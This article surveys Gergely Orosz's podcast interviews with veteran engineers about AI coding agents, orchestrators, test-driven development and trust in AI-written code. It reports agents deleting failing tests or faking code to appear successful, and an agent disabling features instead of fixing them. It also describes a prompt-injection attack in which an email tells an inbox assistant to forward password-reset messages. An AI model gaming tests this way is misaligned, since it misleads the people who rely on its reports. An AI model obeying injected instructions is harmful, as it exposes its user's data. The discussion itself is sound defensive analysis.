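# Gergely Orosz's podcast conversations on AI with veteran software engineers

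## The podcast, its host and its guests

The Pragmatic Engineer is a podcast in which Gergely Orosz, a former engineer at Skype and Uber, interviews people who build software. It grew out of his newsletter of the same name. *Az AI-korban már Zuckerberg is pánikol* (Bőle, 2026), an interview for the Hungarian trade outlet HWSW, reports that the newsletter had 1.1 million subscribers by June 2026. On The Pragmatic Engineer's sponsorship page, Orosz says a new episode gets 500,000 to 650,000 views and plays in its first 30 days. About 60% of respondents to his audience survey are software engineers, and another 25% manage software engineers.

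The first episode, The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI tools for software engineers, but without the hype*, came out on 25 September 2024. The guest was Simon Willison, co-creator of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Willison (2024) wrote that day that his favourite topic had been the "(very legitimate) reasons" why many engineers resist AI programming tools. In the episode notes, Orosz promised a new conversation every other Wednesday, but he later sped up. He had published 72 episodes by 19 August 2026, and that autumn he released a new one about once a week.

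Most episodes run for well over an hour and follow the guest's whole career, so the share of time spent on AI varies widely. Steve Yegge's 91-minute episode from March 2026 is nearly all about AI. Martin Kleppmann's episode lasts 85 minutes and spends about seven and a half on formal verification, the part most relevant to AI. Other episodes, such as one on the early years of WhatsApp, touch on AI only near the end.

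### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, including code, in response to a request. It is trained on very large amounts of text. LLMs that guests often mention include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An LLM can consider only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. It can also give different results for the same request, which engineers call non-determinism.

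A coding agent is an LLM that edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, corrects its work based on the results, and repeats until it judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A programmer using a chat assistant asks for a piece of code and pastes it in, while one using an agent describes a task and comes back to a finished change. An orchestrator is software that starts, assigns and supervises several agents at once.

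An integrated development environment (IDE) is the editor in which programmers traditionally write, search and debug code. IDEs automated some chores long before LLMs, such as renaming a function throughout a project. Yegge now disputes that a good engineer needs an IDE, and has debated this with Nathan Sobo, who created one called Zed.

Vibe coding, in the narrow sense, means having AI write software without reading the code. On a blog page about programming with AI, Willison calls it "the less responsible subset" of such programming. Yegge, who wrote the book *Vibe Coding* with Gene Kim, uses the phrase for programming through AI in general. So when Yegge recommends vibe coding and Willison warns about it, they are partly talking about different things.

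### The conversations

Twelve conversations with veteran engineers show how the discussion developed. Eleven are podcast episodes, and the other took place on stage at the Pragmatic Summit, a conference Orosz held in San Francisco on 11 February 2026.

| Date | Guest | Known for | Main AI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Simon Willison | Co-creator of Django; early and public experimenter with LLMs | What the tools are good for, and why many engineers resist them |
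| 2025 | Steve Yegge | Engineer at Amazon and Google; long, blunt essays on the industry | What AI does to developer productivity |
| June 2025 | Kent Beck | Creator of Extreme Programming; pioneer of test-driven development (writing a failing test before the code) | Whether that discipline helps with coding agents |
| November 2025 | Martin Fowler | Chief scientist at Thoughtworks; author on software design | How AI will change software engineering |
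| February 2026 | Grady Booch | Co-creator of UML, a notation for drawing software designs | Whether AI opens a "third golden age" of the field |
| February 2026 (live event) | Kent Beck and Martin Fowler | As above | How AI compares with earlier upheavals in technology |
| March 2026 | Steve Yegge | As above; also creator of Gas Town, an orchestrator | Whether coding by hand will disappear |
| April 2026 | David Heinemeier Hansson | Creator of Ruby on Rails, a web framework; co-founder of the software company 37signals | Why he gave up typing his own code |
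| April 2026 | Martin Kleppmann | Author of *Designing Data-Intensive Applications* | Whether AI makes formal verification (mathematical proof that code is correct) more important |
| April 2026 | Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher | Creators of the coding agent Pi and the web framework Flask | Where agents fall short, and the risks of automating too much |
| July 2026 | Kent Beck | As above | Whether trust in code can grow as fast as the code does |
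| August 2026 | Charity Majors | Co-founder of Honeycomb, which sells tools for watching software as it runs | How to keep software reliable when code is cheap |

Orosz (2026), in *Cycles of disruption in the tech industry*, published an account of the stage interview in April.

Several later episodes cover the same questions. The notes to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Scaling Slack and GitHub with Maude Lemaire*, from 5 November 2026, describe how Lemaire uses AI in her work but makes the judgment calls herself. Casey Muratori, a game developer who campaigns for faster software, explained in August why he prefers to write code by hand. Peter Mattis, co-founder of the database company Cockroach Labs, is nearly the opposite. Before AI, he had shipped around 100,000 lines of database code a year. He had since drifted into management, and said in September that AI had brought him back to programming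 with no drop in quality. Addy Osmani, formerly of Google, and Sam Newman, who writes about software architecture, both discussed "cognitive surrender", the habit of letting AI do one's thinking. Orosz also interviewed people who make the leading agents, including Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, in March and Tibo Sottiaux, who oversees Codex at OpenAI, in September.

### Orosz's change of view

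Orosz was at first unsure about AI coding tools. In June 2025 he gave a conference talk in London about how engineers were using LLMs. He concluded, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering with LLMs in 2025*, that the tools were spreading and would probably change the work, but that nobody yet knew how. He advised engineers to experiment with an open and critical mind. In the longer written version of the same title (2025), he warned that the executives praising AI's coding ability had AI products to sell. He also described a team using the coding agent Devin, whose code had a bug that generated millions of unwanted analytics records and cost the team $733.

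Like many others, he also doubted the March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would soon write nearly all code.

In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Orosz (2026) describes using the models of late 2025 over a winter break to build features he had put off for months, including group subscriptions for his newsletter. He prompted the models, reviewed their output, checked that the tests passed, and released a few hundred lines of code. Later, while travelling, he did the same from his phone. Claude Code made the changes and submitted them for approval, GitHub ran the tests, and Orosz read and accepted the results. By the time the article appeared, on 6 January 2026, he had stopped writing code by hand. He found prompting as quick as typing, even in code he knew well.

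His experience was a narrow test, as he partly acknowledged. The phone work was low-risk, automated tests covered all the business logic, and he was using popular technologies on which LLMs have plenty of training data. But others reached similar conclusions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had called coding tools overhyped in October 2025 and reversed that view in late December. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on Fowler's website, dates the change to November and quotes Willison, who thought the models had improved only gradually but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that let them solve much harder problems.

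Orosz now thought that Amodei's forecast had come true, at least for some people. He cited Cherny, who reported that AI had written all of the code he contributed to Claude Code in December. Orosz acknowledged that Cherny has an incentive to show off his product and that outsiders cannot inspect its code, but he accepted the claim because he trusted Cherny and because it matched his own experience.

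The prediction he drew from this was more careful than the article's title. He assumed that during 2026 AI tools would become good enough to generate about 90% or more of the code "for many devs and teams". He expected startups and brand-new projects to get there first, and thought some teams would have good reasons not to rely on AI. By late February he recalled it more simply, as a prediction that AI would write almost all code. He also had reservations about the change. In *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, a passage from the same article that he republished separately, Orosz says it feels as if "something valuable is being taken away".

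Orosz told Yegge much the same in an interview recorded in January and released in March, The Pragmatic Engineer's *From IDEs to AI Agents with Steve Yegge* (2026). He asked when Yegge had realised that the days of coding by hand were over, a claim on the back cover of Yegge's book. Orosz himself had realised it only "recently with Opus 4.5". Yegge had reached that conclusion more than a year before, following Erik Meijer, a programming language designer who had concluded the same about his own life's work. Orosz then pointed out that engineers can draw curves but never know when they will flatten, and asked why Yegge expected this one to keep rising.

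*The Future of Software Engineering with AI* (Orosz, 2026) describes an embedded engineer Orosz met at the February summit, who programs the computers inside devices in C and assembly language. This engineer still wrote more code by hand than with agents, and was the only person Orosz spoke to in San Francisco who had not yet given in to them. Even so, agents had been producing between a third and a half of the engineer's low-level code since Opus 4.5 came out, and the share was rising. The case counts against "almost all code" as a description of early 2026, but it gives little reason to think that agents' share was falling. It is also only one conversation, at a conference for people who follow such tools closely.

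In August 2026 Orosz introduced Majors's episode with her view that scepticism about AI had been rational in 2025 but had less and less place in 2026. The Muratori interview came out two weeks later.

### Sponsors and guests' interests

Companies that sell AI programming tools have advertised on the podcast from the beginning. Codeium, which sold an AI code assistant, sponsored the first episode, which was billed as free of hype. The sponsors of The Pragmatic Engineer's *TDD, AI agents and coding with Kent Beck*, the 2025 interview, included Augment Code, another assistant, and Sonar, which sells automated code checking. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Past podcast sponsors* also lists CodeRabbit, which promises to halve the time spent on code review. The sponsors of Majors's episode included Antithesis, which sells a way to verify software without human review, and Buildkite, which says its product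 can handle whatever load coding agents put on it.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Ethics Statement*, which sets out Orosz's own rules, sponsors have no say in an episode's content and cannot hear it before release, and guests do not pay to appear. Most of his income comes from newsletter subscribers. He owns no shares in public companies but has small stakes in some startups, which he promises to disclose. In July 2026, for example, he disclosed in the notes on The Pragmatic Engineer's episode list that he had invested in the company of that week's guest host. Listeners have to take his word that he follows the rules.

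The advertising can still closely match the conversation. In the March 2026 episode, an advertisement for Sonar comes right after Yegge explains Meijer's view that people are done writing code. The advertisement repeats Meijer's claim and adds that someone still has to verify what the AI writes. This doesn't show that Sonar influenced Yegge, since an advertisement can easily be fitted to a conversation afterwards. But listeners hear the case for buying a checking tool as if it were the next step in the discussion.

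Nothing in the public record suggests that a sponsor changed a question or an answer. Augment Code, one of the sponsors, gains if agents write most code, while two others, Sonar and Antithesis, gain if people worry about what agents write. Sponsors can therefore benefit as much from a guest's caution about AI code as from a guest's enthusiasm, so it makes little sense to discount only the enthusiasts.

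Some guests have commercial interests of their own. Beck hosts a podcast called Still Burning, which carries an advertisement for a product that lets agents review code and write changes, apparently Augment Code again. WorkOS, a regular sponsor of Orosz's show, also advertises there. Yegge used to work at Sourcegraph on its coding assistant, Cody, and Gene Kim mentioned that job when introducing a conference talk by Yegge. By January 2026 Yegge was, in his own words, unemployed. He had a book to promote, but Gas Town was free, and he told most developers not to use it. His earlier praise of AI tools calls for more skepticism than what he said in 2026.

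Other guests' views are harder to explain by financial interest. Heinemeier Hansson's company sells project-management and email software, and in January Orosz cited him as someone whose opinion had flipped even though he had no ties to an AI vendor. Zechner and Ronacher came on the podcast to discuss their reservations, although Orosz describes both as "heavily invested" in building AI tools. Their warnings deserve some extra weight because both stand to lose by giving them.

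The guests also know one another, and some know the host well. When they agree about AI, they have often already discussed it with each other. Days before the summit, Fowler and Thoughtworks gathered about 50 people in Utah, including Beck, Yegge and Orosz, to discuss the future of software development. Beck and Yegge helped draft a joint statement there. Beck had earlier written an article with Orosz on measuring developers' productivity.

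## How much programming to hand to AI agents

### Willison in 2024

In the first episode of The Pragmatic Engineer, released in September 2024, Willison said he mostly asked models for pieces of code small enough to check himself. GitHub Copilot completed lines as he typed. He asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of his questions in a browser, and used GPT-4o when he wanted a model that could run its own Python code. On a fiddly problem, he might watch GPT-4o try five or six times before something worked. Coding agents now run code and retry in the same way on whole projects.

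Willison most valued being able to attempt things he would once have skipped. He had put a program written in Go into daily use, though he was not a Go programmer. The model supplied the syntax, while he supplied automated tests and drew on 20 years of experience to read Go well enough to judge the code.

Copilot had no manual, and Willison learned by trial and error that it completes a function better if the programmer first types a clear name and labelled inputs. He also learned that the models of the time were strong in Python and JavaScript, weaker in Rust, and hopeless at counting. Many engineers asked one question, got a poor answer and decided the tools were all hype. He thought they had skipped the work that makes the tools useful. But practice can also teach the wrong lessons. Programmers pick up prompting habits, he said, the way a dog that once found a hamburger in a bush will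 check that bush for two years.

Orosz's survey of about 200 engineers was consistent with this, as those with less than six months' experience of AI tools thought less of them. But many of the unimpressed had tried the tools a few times and stopped, so the survey doesn't show that practice changes people's minds.

Willison thought some of the resistance came from ethical objections rather than inexperience. AI companies had trained their models on huge amounts of copyrighted work without permission. He left the legal question to lawyers, but he thought it plainly unfair that people used image models in place of the artists whose work had gone into them. Code raised a similar problem, because open-source licences often require credit to the original programmer and a model's output gives none. He compared refusing to use such models to being vegan. He found the argument strong and respected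 people who acted on it, but had not done so himself.

The other reason was fear, which he had felt too. He built his main project, Datasette, because he believes everyone should be able to ask questions of a database. Then he uploaded a database file to ChatGPT and asked it a question, and it wrote the right query, ran it and answered. He wondered what purpose he still served, and decided that Datasette would have to do the job better than ChatGPT, so he began exploring how to add AI features to it. He was also optimistic about his job, because he expected to get far more out of the tools than someone who had never programmed. But he worried that people with principled objections to the tools would fall behind colleagues who didn't share them.

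He also holds himself to the rule that programmers should not commit model-written code (add it to a project's permanent record) unless they understand it.

### Willison by November 2026

He later moved away from that position. Willison (2025) wrote in October that a key skill might be knowing when not to review every line closely, and that this felt "deeply uncomfortable". In April 2026 he estimated in *podcast-appearances*, a feed about his interviews on other shows, that 95% of the code he produced was not typed by him. Six months earlier he had thought a ban on typing code was crazy. By then the software company StrongDM had also adopted a rule that nobody reads the code either. Willison advised that unread code is fine when only its author will suffer from the bugs, but that programmers should step back once other people depend on it.

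A month later he admitted that his own practice had slipped. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026), a blog post arguing that developers still need some connection to their code, quotes his remarks of 5 May. He trusted Claude Code to get routine jobs right, such as running a database query and returning the results, and no longer reviewed the code it wrote for them. He felt guilty about this and wondered whether it was responsible to use unreviewed code in production.

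By August, Willison (2026) was describing the key skill as giving an agent confident instructions and then confidently verifying that it had made the right change. Verification sometimes means reading every line, but he thought reading had never been the most effective check.

By November, agents were making most of Willison's code changes, according to his *268 posts tagged “coding-agents”*. They submit the changes as pull requests, or sets of proposed edits, which he reviews and revises before accepting. He had become more impressed by agents but didn't find them easier to use. In September he wrote that they made software engineering harder, because getting the most from them takes "extraordinary discipline and knowledge". In October he typed one sentence on his phone asking Claude Code for a database extension. It ran for more than 12 hours and produced far more code than he could review.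 The implementation appeared complete, but he didn't know what it was worth if he was never going to understand it.

### Yegge's eight levels

Yegge has arranged this kind of change into a ladder. He first drew it on a board in Australia, for a room of engineers whose screens showed how differently they worked: some had an editor open, others had given most of the space to an agent. He went through the levels on The Pragmatic Engineer in March 2026:

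1. The programmer uses no AI.
2. An agent works inside the IDE and asks permission for each action.
3. The programmer stops requiring permission and lets the agent get on with it.
4. The conversation with the agent takes over the screen. The programmer follows what the agent is doing and no longer reads every diff, the line-by-line display of what changed.
5. The programmer works only through the agent and looks at the code in an IDE later.
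6. Bored while the agent is busy, the programmer starts another, then more. Soon there is always one waiting for an answer.
7. The programmer loses track. In Yegge's example, an instruction goes to the wrong agent, which builds a large project inside an unrelated one.
8. An orchestrator coordinates the agents.

Yegge's account led to a last step that he never numbered aloud. He wanted Claude Code to run Claude Code, and he eventually built software to do this.

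Orosz opened the episode by saying that 70% of engineers were stuck on the bottom levels. Near the end, while discussing engineers whose employers still gave them Copilot, Yegge guessed that "probably still 70%" weren't doing this kind of work. He cited no survey and did not connect the number to particular levels.

He was sure that the higher levels were better. He had once told a conference that anyone still using an IDE was a bad engineer, but he took that back on the podcast because some engineers he knew were better than him and still at level one or two. They ask Cursor, an AI-assisted editor, a few questions, review its code carefully and check it in. He said he pitied them and expected them to lose their jobs.

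The ladder combines how many agents a programmer runs with how little of the agents' code the programmer reads, though one can be high without the other. By April 2026 Willison was sometimes running four agents at once, which would put him at level six, but he was still working out which changes he could responsibly leave unread. A high level shows that a programmer trusts agents, but the resulting code may still be unreliable.

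### Gas Town

Gas Town is Yegge's attempt at level eight. The user talks to one agent, the mayor, which passes work to the others. Developers disagree about how much text to put in a model's context window. Some fill it with as much background on the project as it will hold. Others keep it short, because costs climb steeply as the text grows and the model starts to lose track. Yegge noticed that he did both, depending on the job, so he divided the agents under the mayor into two kinds. "Polecats" get small, self-contained tasks with full instructions and a short context. "Crew" get hard design problems, and Yegge has them read all the relevant documents before he starts a long discussion with them.

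Orosz suggested that polecats might one day be ordinary subagents, the temporary helpers a coding agent can start. Yegge replied that they already were, with some additions. Each polecat has its own identity and inbox, and the user can check on a stuck one and prod it. Even so, he compared using Gas Town to running a factory by telephone, because most of the work happens out of sight.

Steve Yegge meant it when he advised people not to use Gas Town, his agent orchestrator. He had deliberately built something too hard for the models of the day, and even Opus 4.5 was "barely enough". Many of Gas Town's roles existed only to monitor other agents and make up for their lapses, and he expected better models to make those roles unnecessary. He wanted to change what engineers thought possible. In 2025 they had told him that orchestration would never work, but after Gas Town they told him he was being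 a bit aggressive.

People used it anyway, and some looked for tasks where messy results would be good enough. A company that sets up custom data centres saw a possible use for it in three months of tedious installation work, which had a clear test of success. Yegge's contact there also considered using it on systems that had already crashed, thinking AI could hardly make them worse, but Yegge warned that it could make them a lot worse.

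### Orosz's objections

Yegge did not read the code that Gas Town's agents wrote. Orosz compared this to setting a thousand interns loose until a senior engineer has to clean up, and asked whether the results were as bad as he imagined. Yegge answered that, as of January 2026, he thought agents could build software of between half a million and five million lines, probably nearer half a million, before it "dissolves into a mess". He expected the next Anthropic model to raise the limit to a few million lines.

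He added that large companies have hundreds of millions of lines or more. Orosz pointed out that they don't keep them in one codebase, and that a few million lines can occupy 50 to 200 people. Yegge replied that nearly every company has a monolith, a single large program that holds most of its code, with some smaller services around it. A monolith will not fit in a context window. He said no model would be able to fix one on request within 18 months (by mid-2027), so companies should break theirs up or think about rewriting them.

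The line counts were estimates from experience, but a later project gives some idea of how well they have held up. Willison's *408 posts tagged “ai-assisted-programming”* describes how Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in another programming language. The rewrite added more than a million lines, most of them in 11 days, and Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June 2026. Agents passed the low end of Yegge's range within about five months, roughly as he expected. But they had the unusual help of a working program to copy and a test suite with a million checks, so Bun is much weaker evidence about a new program of that size, where nobody has written down the right answers in advance.

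A finished rewrite also has to keep up with changes to the original. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, counted 340,000 lines of Rust that agents had produced from curl's 185,000 lines of C. Willison quotes him as saying that curl's own developers fixed more than 200 bugs in the roughly three weeks this took, and that none of the rewrites included those fixes.

Yegge called Gas Town "a huge mess" and admitted that critics who expected him to program himself into a corner were close to right. It had been broken for most of the week while he moved it to a new database, and he got it working again just before flying to the interview. Its agents also kept reviving what he calls heresies, design mistakes that he had tried to remove. Orosz asked whether this pained him, since he could step in as the architect and prevent it. Yegge, a former vice-president of engineering, answered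 that 80 agents are much like 80 engineers, and that any engineer can make a mess too.

Orosz also asked for an example of production software built with an orchestrator, because from the outside little seemed to have changed. Yegge didn't name one. He suggested that companies were wary of tools whose results vary, and that large firms couldn't absorb what their fastest engineers produced.

By October, Willison had a better answer in Spawn, an online game whose players change its world by prompting. According to Jacob Sansbury, one of its developers, a swarm of agents builds the game, releases new code every hour and uses more than $3 million worth of AI a month. When the team had GPT-6 Astra apply fixes from a security review, it switched off all the insecure features instead of repairing them. Willison thought the method worked surprisingly well for a game, but had trouble imagining it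 where failures were more serious.

Yegge gave two arguments that models would keep improving. The first was that sceptics had said models had peaked at each new release since GPT-3.5, and had been wrong each time. The second was that the mistakes users complain about go back into training, so the next model makes fewer of them. He later agreed that the curve must flatten once the world runs short of resources, but he expected at least two more cycles first, which would make models at least 16 times smarter. Nobody can check that figure, because it has no unit. He was right that models would keep improving, at least through 2026. Willison (2026) had described the models of November 2025 as an inflection point, and by late November 2026 he was writing about three inflection points in twelve months.

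Orosz then asked whether someone who followed Yegge's advice would be all right if the models stopped improving. Yegge said they would be fine because "the damage is done". He argued that Opus 4.5 could already handle a task of limited size, and that engineers could build layers around it, as they do around a nuclear reactor, until it did all the engineering. Willison had given Orosz a milder answer to the same worry in 2024, saying that people would find better ways to use models even if the models stood still for two years. Willison's answer is easier to accept, because Yegge had just said that Opus 4.5 could barely run Gas Town and could not handle monoliths. If models had stopped improving at that point, people would still have had a lot of engineering to do.

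### Working agent-first, and slowing down

Heinemeier Hansson changed his habits faster than Willison did. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast that he typed out all his code. Six months later, The Pragmatic Engineer introduced his April 2026 episode by saying that he now took an agent-first approach and barely wrote code by hand. His standards of quality and craft reportedly stayed the same, though that is hard for an outsider to confirm. He changed his mind over the same winter as Orosz, which suggests that the tools had improved enough to win over programmers who had good reasons to turn down earlier ones.

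Heinemeier Hansson typed his own code in 2025 and stopped in 2026. Both choices could have been right, which fits Majors's view that scepticism has become harder to justify since 2025. But that view only addresses doubts about whether agents are useful at all, and leaves open how much programming to hand over to them.

Zechner and Ronacher think agents are useful, and Ronacher has built a game with Pi, Zechner's self-modifying agent. But in their episode, three weeks after Heinemeier Hansson's, they argued that developers were automating too much. They discussed the problems that arise when non-engineers write code and the flood of agent-written contributions to open-source projects. The episode notes title one part of the conversation "Slow the F down". Ronacher puts human judgment at the centre of his own work with agents.

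Ronacher gave a fuller reason in a July 2026 essay, *The Tower Keeps Rising*, which Willison quotes. Before agents, a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's part of a system usually had to read the code, ask questions and perhaps negotiate with another team. Ronacher grants that much of this was waste, but says the rest was how programmers passed on their understanding of the system and found out whether they still agreed about it. With an agent, a programmer can make the change without doing any of this.

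This is a serious problem for Yegge's comparison between 80 agents and 80 engineers. A vice-president doesn't need to read the code because the engineers do, and they can explain it to each other and to the boss. In Gas Town, no person has that knowledge. Ronacher's argument matters less for someone working alone, as Yegge was on Gas Town and Willison is on many of his projects, since there are fewer colleagues to coordinate with. It matters much more in companies, where Yegge thinks engineers need to catch up.

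### Two predictions, checked in December 2026

Yegge predicted that by the end of 2026 most people would program by talking to a face on a screen. He said agents produce "waterfalls of text" and most people read too slowly to keep up. He imagined Gas Town's mayor as a talking fox that would look into a problem when asked.

With less than four weeks of the year left, Yegge's prediction looks wrong. He also expected early demonstrations, and those did appear. In Spawn, players can speak or type requests to a white-haired character labelled "tap to talk", who builds what they ask for. In the autumn, Willison added a feature to his blog almost entirely by voice while cooking dinner. He found that unusual enough to write an article about it, and most of his changes still reach him as written pull requests.

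His prediction about Gas Town was closer. In January he said it would last about four months, and later in the same conversation he said something better would replace it within six. By June, Claude Code could do much of the same job itself. With a feature called dynamic workflows, it writes a small program that starts and coordinates a network of subagents. Sumner used this for the Bun rewrite and Willison for his 12-hour database extension. Orosz's guess that polecats would turn into ordinary subagents also looks right.

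Whether Gas Town is dead is less clear, since people can keep using a tool after a rival appears. Software Engineering Daily's *Gas Town, Beads, and the Rise of Agentic Development with Steve Yegge* describes it as one of several tools Yegge built to experiment with coordinating agents. He had told Orosz that he wasn't attached to it.

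## Testing and trusting code written by AI

### Test-driven development

Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery but delivers orders of £50 or more for free. A programmer who practises test-driven development (TDD) begins by writing a test that requires the program to return a total of £25 for a £20 basket. There is no program yet, so the test fails. The programmer then writes just enough code to make it pass, which could mean adding £5 to every order. The next test requires a total of £60 for a £60 basket. It fails because the code adds £5, so the programmer adds the rule about £50. Once both tests pass, the programmer tidies the code, perhaps by giving names to the numbers 5 and 50, and runs the tests again to check that everything still works. The tests stay in the project, so if someone breaks the delivery rule a year later, one of them will probably fail.

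An agent can go through the same cycle very quickly, but it can go wrong in ways that TDD doesn't guard against. If it misreads the rule as "more than £50", it may write a test with the same mistake, and the faulty code will pass. It can pass both tests without applying the rule, by returning 25 for a basket of 20 and 60 for a basket of 60. Because it can edit the tests as easily as the code, it can also get every test passing by deleting the ones that fail.

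### Beck's genie

Kent Beck was struggling with deleted tests when he came on the podcast in June 2025. He called AI tools an "unpredictable genie" because they grant wishes, but often not as the person meant them. Beck had been programming for 52 years, and over the last decade he had grown tired of learning new languages and frameworks. Agents handled those details, so he could take on more ambitious projects. He was building a server he had wanted to build for years, using Smalltalk, a language he had first used early in his career. He was also building a program to help code editors work with Smalltalk.

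AI agents introduce regressions, which are faults in things that used to work. The Pragmatic Engineer calls test-driven development (TDD) a "superpower" for this reason. An agent asked to add gift vouchers to a shop's software might also change a delivery rule, and a person reading the changes could easily miss the fault because it may show up in code the agent never touched. Running the old tests after every change catches the fault while it is still clear which change caused it.

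That only works while the tests exist, and Beck was having trouble stopping agents from deleting tests so that the rest would pass. In *Persistent Prompting*, published a month before the episode, Beck (2025) listed the instructions he was tired of repeating. The agent must not write code without a failing test, write more code than the test needs to pass, or save its work unless all tests pass. He also had a rule against deleting tests. These rules are mostly ordinary TDD, and the agent's trouble following them suggests that written instructions were a weak safeguard in 2025.

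In *Genie Wants to Leap*, Beck explains why big changes bring out this behaviour. Suppose an agent has to turn a data structure that holds only one kind of item into one that can hold any kind. Its small changes accumulate until it can neither finish nor easily go back, and it then deletes tests or fakes the code to appear to succeed. Beck's remedy is to keep the old version working beside the new one and test at every step, so the agent never has to get everything right at once.

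Beck has also tried a stricter form of TDD, called TCR, with an AI agent. Under TCR, which he describes in *Genie Sessions*, the programmer saves a change if the tests pass and goes back to the last working version if they fail. Large changes are therefore riskier, because one failing test undoes all the work. But if the agent deletes the failing test first, the remaining tests will pass and the broken code will be saved. The tests need to be somewhere the agent can't edit them, and even then it could fake the answers they expect.

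### Ousterhout's objection

John Ousterhout, a computer scientist who writes about software design, thinks TDD is harmful even when people write all the code themselves. As The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Philosophy of Software Design* (2025) reports, he argued in April 2025 that it makes programmers think about small details before the high-level design. He made an exception for fixing bugs, where it helps to write a test that fails because of the bug and then fix the code until the test passes. Orosz suggested that this objection could explain why TDD had not gained much popularity in the past decade.

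Beck responded on the podcast two months later. His account of TDD in a July 2026 episode is less contentious. According to *Kent Beck's career*, a summary of that episode, he considers TDD a practical tool rather than a moral obligation, and says it works best when a programmer has to alternate quickly between doing and learning. A programmer who already knows the right design needs TDD less, but one who is still learning what the design should be can hardly settle it first, as Ousterhout would like.

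Ousterhout's point matters more with agents. A person doing TDD can stop after any test and rethink the whole design. An agent that follows Beck's rule of writing only what the test requires won't do that unless asked, so it could pass hundreds of tests and still produce a program with no sensible structure. Ousterhout's exception for bugs also covers much of what Beck wants from tests, because a regression is a bug and a test that exposes it is useful whoever wrote the code. By April 2026 Orosz was describing TDD as "back in style".

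### Code and trust

Orosz (2026) wrote in *Ideas* in June that developers were generating at least twice as much code as six months earlier, which he considered a problem for quality and reliability. Beck worried in an essay the same day, and again on the podcast in July, that trust was not growing as fast. He points out in *Trust Factory* that programmers can sometimes repair a mistake about as quickly as they made it, but that trust builds slowly, disappears at once, and may never come back.

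Passing tests provide only part of that trust. Beck's Extreme Programming also had people write code in pairs and combine their work often, so colleagues saw how each other worked and had reasons to rely on each other. A developer working alone with agents can produce features without any of this. Beck's essay "Trust Is the Binding Constraint", published on 30 October 2026, makes the same argument.

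Beck also rejected Dario Amodei's forecast that coding would go away and software engineering would follow. He said that writing code shows people whether they have understood the problem, which they can't learn from an agent's report that everything is done. For example, someone can vibe code the visible part of a payroll system and miss the underlying compliance rules, which are expensive to get wrong. Beck knows such systems from rescuing a payroll project at Chrysler in the 1990s.

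Beck offers no way to measure trust, so nobody can check whether it lags behind code or by how much. The payroll example is stronger because it shows, without relying on a measurement, that a team can't test for a rule it has never heard of.

### Fowler's tolerances

In November 2025 Orosz asked Martin Fowler whether LLMs were the first non-deterministic programming tool to be so widely used. An LLM may give different results for the same input, whereas a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, gives the same result each time. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AI will change software engineering*, Fowler answered that this needed "a whole new way of thinking" and compared it to other kinds of engineering. His wife, a structural engineer, knows roughly how wood, concrete and steel behave, but she plans for the worst case and makes a structure stronger than the calculation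 alone requires. Fowler thought programmers would need their own tolerances for what LLMs might do.

The comparison with structural engineering is useful, but programmers have no table for an LLM like the ones that list the strength of steel. The LLM's maker may also replace it within months.

Fowler gave no example of a tolerance for software, but Facebook had something like one when Beck joined in 2011. Its developers wrote no unit tests (automated tests of small pieces of code), and nobody signed up for Beck's class on TDD, although classes in Argentine tango and Excel were full. Beck was stunned, but came to see that Facebook had other protections. Developers tried each change on their own servers, where they saw its effect immediately, and colleagues reviewed the code. Employees used new versions themselves, and the company released them to the public in stages and went back to the old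 version automatically if something went wrong. Any one of these protections could miss a fault, but several together would limit the harm, even from faults nobody had predicted.

Fowler expected many people to leave too little margin for error, and he predicted "noticeable crashes", particularly in security. He did not say when they would happen or what would count as one. Software also failed before LLMs, so a later breach would support his prediction only if an LLM's unreliability had helped cause it.

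He also discussed a more specific danger, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, reads content from strangers, and can send information out. For example, an attacker could email an assistant that manages someone's inbox, telling it to find password-reset emails and forward them. The assistant receives the owner's instructions and the attacker's as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell whose to follow. If it follows the attacker's, the attacker gets the emails without breaking into anything.

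Tolerating a small failure rate does not help much here, because an attacker can send 100 malicious messages to an assistant that ignores 99 out of 100. The better defence is to remove one of the three conditions, for instance by letting the assistant read and draft emails but never send them. *Martin Fowler & Kent Beck*, a summary of the pair's joint session on stage in February 2026, records alarm at proposals to give AI models full control of email, and a warning that hasty adoption would lead to security incidents.

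### Where Fowler would use LLMs

Fowler finds LLMs useful for making sense of old codebases. He told Orosz about someone who left a startup to help modernise a bank and needed three years to understand the problem. Big companies accumulate software through changes of staff, suppliers and fashion, and nobody planned the result. An LLM can read far more of that code than a newcomer and explain what parts of it do. It is less likely to be able to explain why the bank wanted it that way, since the reason may never have been in the code.

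He also sees a small place for vibe coding, in prototypes and other software that people will soon throw away. He objects that it cuts out the learning that happens when programmers write something, see how it behaves, and adjust their idea of the problem. Someone who never looks at the code misses this, and when the software needs to change, can only ask the agent again and hope it works. This matters little for a prototype that will last a week, but much more for a payroll system, where the programmer would fail to learn things like the hidden rules in Beck's iceberg.

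Fowler thinks refactoring matters more than ever for code that people will keep. Refactoring means changing the structure of code in small steps without changing what it does. Another reason to refactor, from the February session with Beck, is that code with clearly separated parts and good tests helps agents as well as people.

Fowler would combine LLMs with deterministic tools for this work. The example from his episode is OpenRewrite, which changes code according to fixed rules called recipes. Suppose a company has to replace an outdated command in 3,000 files. An agent editing them one at a time might change most of them correctly but handle a few differently. If the LLM writes a recipe instead, a person can check it once and OpenRewrite will apply it the same way everywhere. A bad recipe will be wrong in every file it touches, but one repeated mistake is easier to notice and undo than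 a dozen different ones.

### Yegge's heresies

In Steve Yegge's March 2026 episode, Orosz asked how engineers would recognise the technical debt left by vibe coding, and whether they would need to deal with it at all. Technical debt refers to shortcuts in old code that make later changes harder, and engineers had spent much of the 2010s reducing it.

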